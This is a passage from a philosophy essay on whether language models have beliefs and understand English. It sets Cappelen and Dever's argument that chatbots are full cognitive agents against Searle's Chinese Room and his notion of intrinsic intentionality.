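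McCarthy's criterion makes belief depend partly on what is useful to us. Searle had objected to this, saying that the line between the mental and the nonmental must be intrinsic to the systems, or anyone could treat hurricanes as mental and people as not. A defender of the split can set a stricter standard, that a state counts as a belief only if it combines with others in something like reasoning. The thermostat fails this standard, even if it is useful to tell a child that we have fooled it. Whether a state meets the standard doesn't depend on us, although people may disagree about how much reasoning is enough.

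### Claiming the ordinary sense for machines

Cappelen and Dever reject the concession with which the split begins. They argue that language models understand English, know what its words mean, and have beliefs, desires and intentions in the ordinary sense. They start from what people observe when they use a chatbot. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. From this they reason through a series of connections:

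- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and so has intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They are not functionalists, and they say their argument doesn't depend on any theory of what mental states are. They set consciousness aside.

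Searle would accept that understanding a question requires knowing what its words mean. He starts from the absence of that knowledge and concludes that there is no understanding, whereas Cappelen and Dever start from the presence of understanding and conclude that the knowledge is there too. They think billions of real conversations count for far more than anyone's reaction to a strange story about a man in a room, and they advise philosophers to ignore the story.

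The number of conversations matters less than Cappelen and Dever suggest. Searle's story already includes people outside the room who are convinced that they are dealing with someone who understands Chinese. If they are mistaken, their conviction would be no more reliable if a billion people shared it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we have no good reason to think it mistaken, and that we trust similar observations of other people without first having a theory of meaning. But we know that other people learned language much as we did and have brains like ours. Knowing how a chatbot works may weaken the evidence from a conversation, even if it doesn't cancel it.

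In people, answering well, knowing what words mean and having intentions normally go together, but Cappelen and Dever's starting point doesn't show which of these connections hold in a new kind of system. A defender of the split thinks a machine may have some of the states we would expect in a person and lack others. She can agree with Cappelen and Dever that a model believes things, and cite the same good answers as evidence, without agreeing that it knows what its words mean.

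She can also use Cappelen and Dever's reply to Searle about intrinsic intentionality. They imagine a woman called Alex who thinks, "Quarks come in three colours." Alex could think about quarks only after learning the word from other people, so her thought seems to get its content from their language. Even her perceptions may represent the world as they do because evolution shaped her senses. If content that comes from outside a thinker is only derived, then many human thoughts have only derived content. If Alex's thought is nonetheless a real belief, a model doesn't lack beliefs just because its content comes from outside.

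Cappelen and Dever note that by "intrinsic" Searle meant real content, as opposed to the mere appearance of content and to the meanings of sentences and pictures. He didn't mean, they point out, that the content has no outside source. He can therefore still distinguish Alex from a printed page. Other people may have given her the word "quark", but her thought is about quarks whether or not anyone interprets it, whereas a page means something only because people use such marks to communicate. For a language model, the question is whether its states would still be about quarks if nobody ever read its output.
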